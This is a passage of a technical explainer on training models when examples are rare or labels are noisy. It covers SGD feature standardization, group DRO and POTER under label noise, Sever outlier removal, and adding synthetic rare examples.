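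USEFUL lowered the test error of both SGD and SAM on five image datasets, while duplicating random images helped much less. On a version of Waterbirds with a balanced test set, it raised accuracy by 5.8%, compared with 6.21% for SAM. However, the method assumes clean data, and mislabeled images would collect in the high-loss cluster it duplicates.

### What faster learning costs

Most of these methods make training respond more strongly to a small number of examples, which also makes it respond more strongly to whatever noise they contain. Larsson (2026), in *Feature Normalization under Finite Training Budgets*, works out this trade-off exactly for a model with two yes-or-no features. The common feature is present in half of the examples and the rare one in a fraction q:

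target = β_C × (common − ½) + β_R × (rare − q) + noise

A linear model has two features, each 1 when present and 0 when absent. Both coefficients start at zero, and SGD updates them using one new example at a time. A developer can leave the features alone or standardize them by dividing each by its standard deviation. A rare feature has a small standard deviation, so standardizing makes its updates larger.

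Let b = q × (1 − q), and let σ² be the variance of the noise. Suppose the learning rates are set so that, on average, the error in the common coefficient shrinks by the same fraction h per update either way. For the rare coefficient, the two choices compare as follows:

| Per update | Unscaled | Standardized |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction by which the average error shrinks | 4 × h × b | h |
| Noise variance added | 16 × h² × b × σ² | h² × σ² / b |

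With q at 1% and h at 0.1, standardizing cuts the number of updates needed to halve the rare coefficient's error from about 175 to about 7. But each update also adds about 640 times as much noise variance.

Larsson compares standardizing the features with leaving them unscaled, and keeps the comparison fair by giving each choice its own best constant learning rate and stopping time. The training runs contain only about one to four examples of the rare feature, and the error is measured on cases where that feature is present. Standardizing is better if the rare coefficient is as large as the typical noise and the common one is at most a tenth of that. Leaving the features unscaled is better if the sizes are reversed. Larsson proves both results for any q up to 4%.

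As q approaches zero, explicit formulas give the error for each choice:

standardized = ½ × [V × z + σ² × α / (2 − α) × (1 − z)]

unscaled = ½ × [g + R × z + (σ² + g) × α / (2 − α) × (1 − z)]

Here R is β_R², V is R + β_C² / 4, and α is the step size for the rare coefficient, set separately for each model to minimize its error. If T is the expected number of rare examples, z = e^(−T × α × (2 − α)) is the share of the starting error that remains. The standardized model learns both signals slowly, so V × z includes an unlearned part of each. The unscaled model learns the common signal completely and leaves only R × z, but a step large enough for the rare coefficient keeps the common one noisy, which adds g = σ² × α / (8 − α).

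With V and σ² both 1 and T = 2, the error before training is 0.5, and the formulas give these results after it:

| Share of the starting error due to the rare feature | Unscaled | Standardized |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.229 |
| 50% | 0.163 | 0.229 |
| 84% | 0.229 | 0.229 |
| 100% | 0.256 | 0.229 |

The better choice changes exactly once as the rare feature's share grows. With enough rare examples, standardizing becomes the better choice even when the common signal is stronger, as long as the rare feature has some effect.

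A developer would normally choose between standardized and unscaled models by testing them on held-out data, but that data may contain no rare cases. In one of Larsson's simulations, the rare feature appeared in 0.5% of cases, and more than half of the 128-example validation sets contained no rare case. Selection then relied on overall error, and the standardized models did far worse than the unscaled ones on rare cases. The standardized models did better when the validation set included some rare cases. The theorems cover only SGD with a constant learning rate, so they don't show how much noise Adam or Muon adds when it enlarges weak updates.

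### Hard examples and wrong labels

Label noise is the most serious problem for all methods that favor poorly fitted examples. Suppose 30% of the training labels in Waterbirds are flipped at random. About 1,049 of the 3,498 landbirds on land are then labeled "waterbird", and only about 39 of the 56 real waterbirds on land keep that label. Among images labeled "waterbird" with land in the background, mislabeled ones outnumber correct ones by about 27 to 1, so upweighting this group mostly upweights mistakes. Even with 10% of labels flipped, the ratio is about 7 to 1.

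Jo and colleagues measured the drop in worst-group accuracy. Their comparison included AFR, which retrains a network's last layer with more weight on high-loss examples, and KNN-RAD, which first tries to correct labels using each example's nearest neighbors.

| Waterbirds labels flipped | Group DRO | AFR | KNN-RAD | POTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6% | 88.3% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| 10% | 72.9% | 58.7% | 82.4% | 89.4% |
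| 20% | 54.3% | 61.2% | 74.7% | 87.9% |
| 30% | 52.2% | 52.9% | 68.9% | 85.3% |

With 30% of the labels wrong, group DRO did worse on its worst group than standard training does with clean labels. Using neighboring examples to correct labels helps when errors are spread evenly, but it fails when they are concentrated in the small groups. With 60% of the labels wrong in the minority groups and none elsewhere, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 7.5% for KNN-RAD and 78.3% for POTER.

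POTER distinguishes exceptions from labeling errors by comparing training examples with a reference set of held-out examples that have correct labels and known groups. A landbird labeled "waterbird" gets a low weight, however high its loss, because it looks unlike the real waterbirds in that set. A valid rare case that looks like nothing in the set would presumably get a low weight too. Jo and colleagues leave open what happens when the set lacks a whole group.

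### Removing outliers instead

Robust statistics makes the opposite assumption, that the examples that influence a model most are probably bad. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that removes such examples in rounds. The method fits a model as usual, computes each example's gradient at the fitted parameters and subtracts the average gradient from each. It then finds the direction in which these gradients vary most, scores each example by the square of its gradient's component in that direction, removes the highest scorers and fits the model again.

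The direction matters because bad examples do the most damage when they all push the model the same way. Simpler filters, which remove examples with a high loss or an unusual input, can miss a coordinated group of examples that each look normal. The researchers planted such groups in two real datasets. When planted examples made up 1% of a spam filter's training data, the test error was at most 7.4% with Sever and 13.4% to 20.5% with the alternatives, compared with 3% on clean data. In a drug-design dataset with 10% planted examples, Sever's error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the alternatives and 1.23 on clean data. Most of the simpler filters did worse on this dataset than no filter because they mainly removed good examples.

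Sever's guaranteed error bound does not grow with the number of parameters, provided the gradients of the good examples don't vary too much in any direction. Long-tailed data can easily break that condition. Sever searches for large gradients that point the same way, and a valid group such as the waterbirds on land may have them.

The toy problem shows the risk if one of the ten exceptions has its target mistyped as 1,000. The first round gives that example by far the highest score, and removing it brings c back from 1.009 to about 0.009. If a second round removes the next nine, it removes all the remaining exceptions, and c falls to 0. In theory, Sever stops once the variation in the gradients is below a threshold, and a well-chosen threshold could save the exceptions. But the version in the experiments removed a fixed share of examples in each of a fixed number of rounds. Those experiments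 measured overall test error, which would hardly change if the filter had discarded a small valid group.

### Getting more rare examples

New examples add information that reweighting or duplicating old ones cannot. Sagawa and colleagues approximate the gap between a group's training loss and its test loss as C/√n, where n is the number of different examples in the group and C is a constant. By that rule, quadrupling the number of different examples would halve the gap, but repeating the old ones would leave it unchanged. In their strongly regularized Waterbirds model, test accuracy was 15.4 points below training accuracy for the smallest group and 1.0 point below for the largest.

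Some new examples may be essential, since reweighting cannot help a group that is missing from the data. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 82.2% with the full training set to 27.6% without the 240 minority images.

Collecting rare cases at random is slow. If a case makes up one example in 10,000, finding 1,000 of them means searching about 10 million examples, and someone has to recognize them. It is quicker to make them. A program can paste a waterbird onto a picture of a field, an image generator can add examples to a small group, and an editor can restate rare facts in a few words, which has led a language model to learn several times as many of them. But a developer can make only the cases that someone has thought of, and a generator that gets a case wrong will repeat the error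 in every copy, making it look like a pattern.

More examples of a group also help less if they are all alike. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of bird species within a minority group of Waterbirds between training and testing. Most existing methods then showed a notable drop in worst-group accuracy, even though the training data included that group. Pasting the same few species onto more backgrounds would not have prepared a model for that change.
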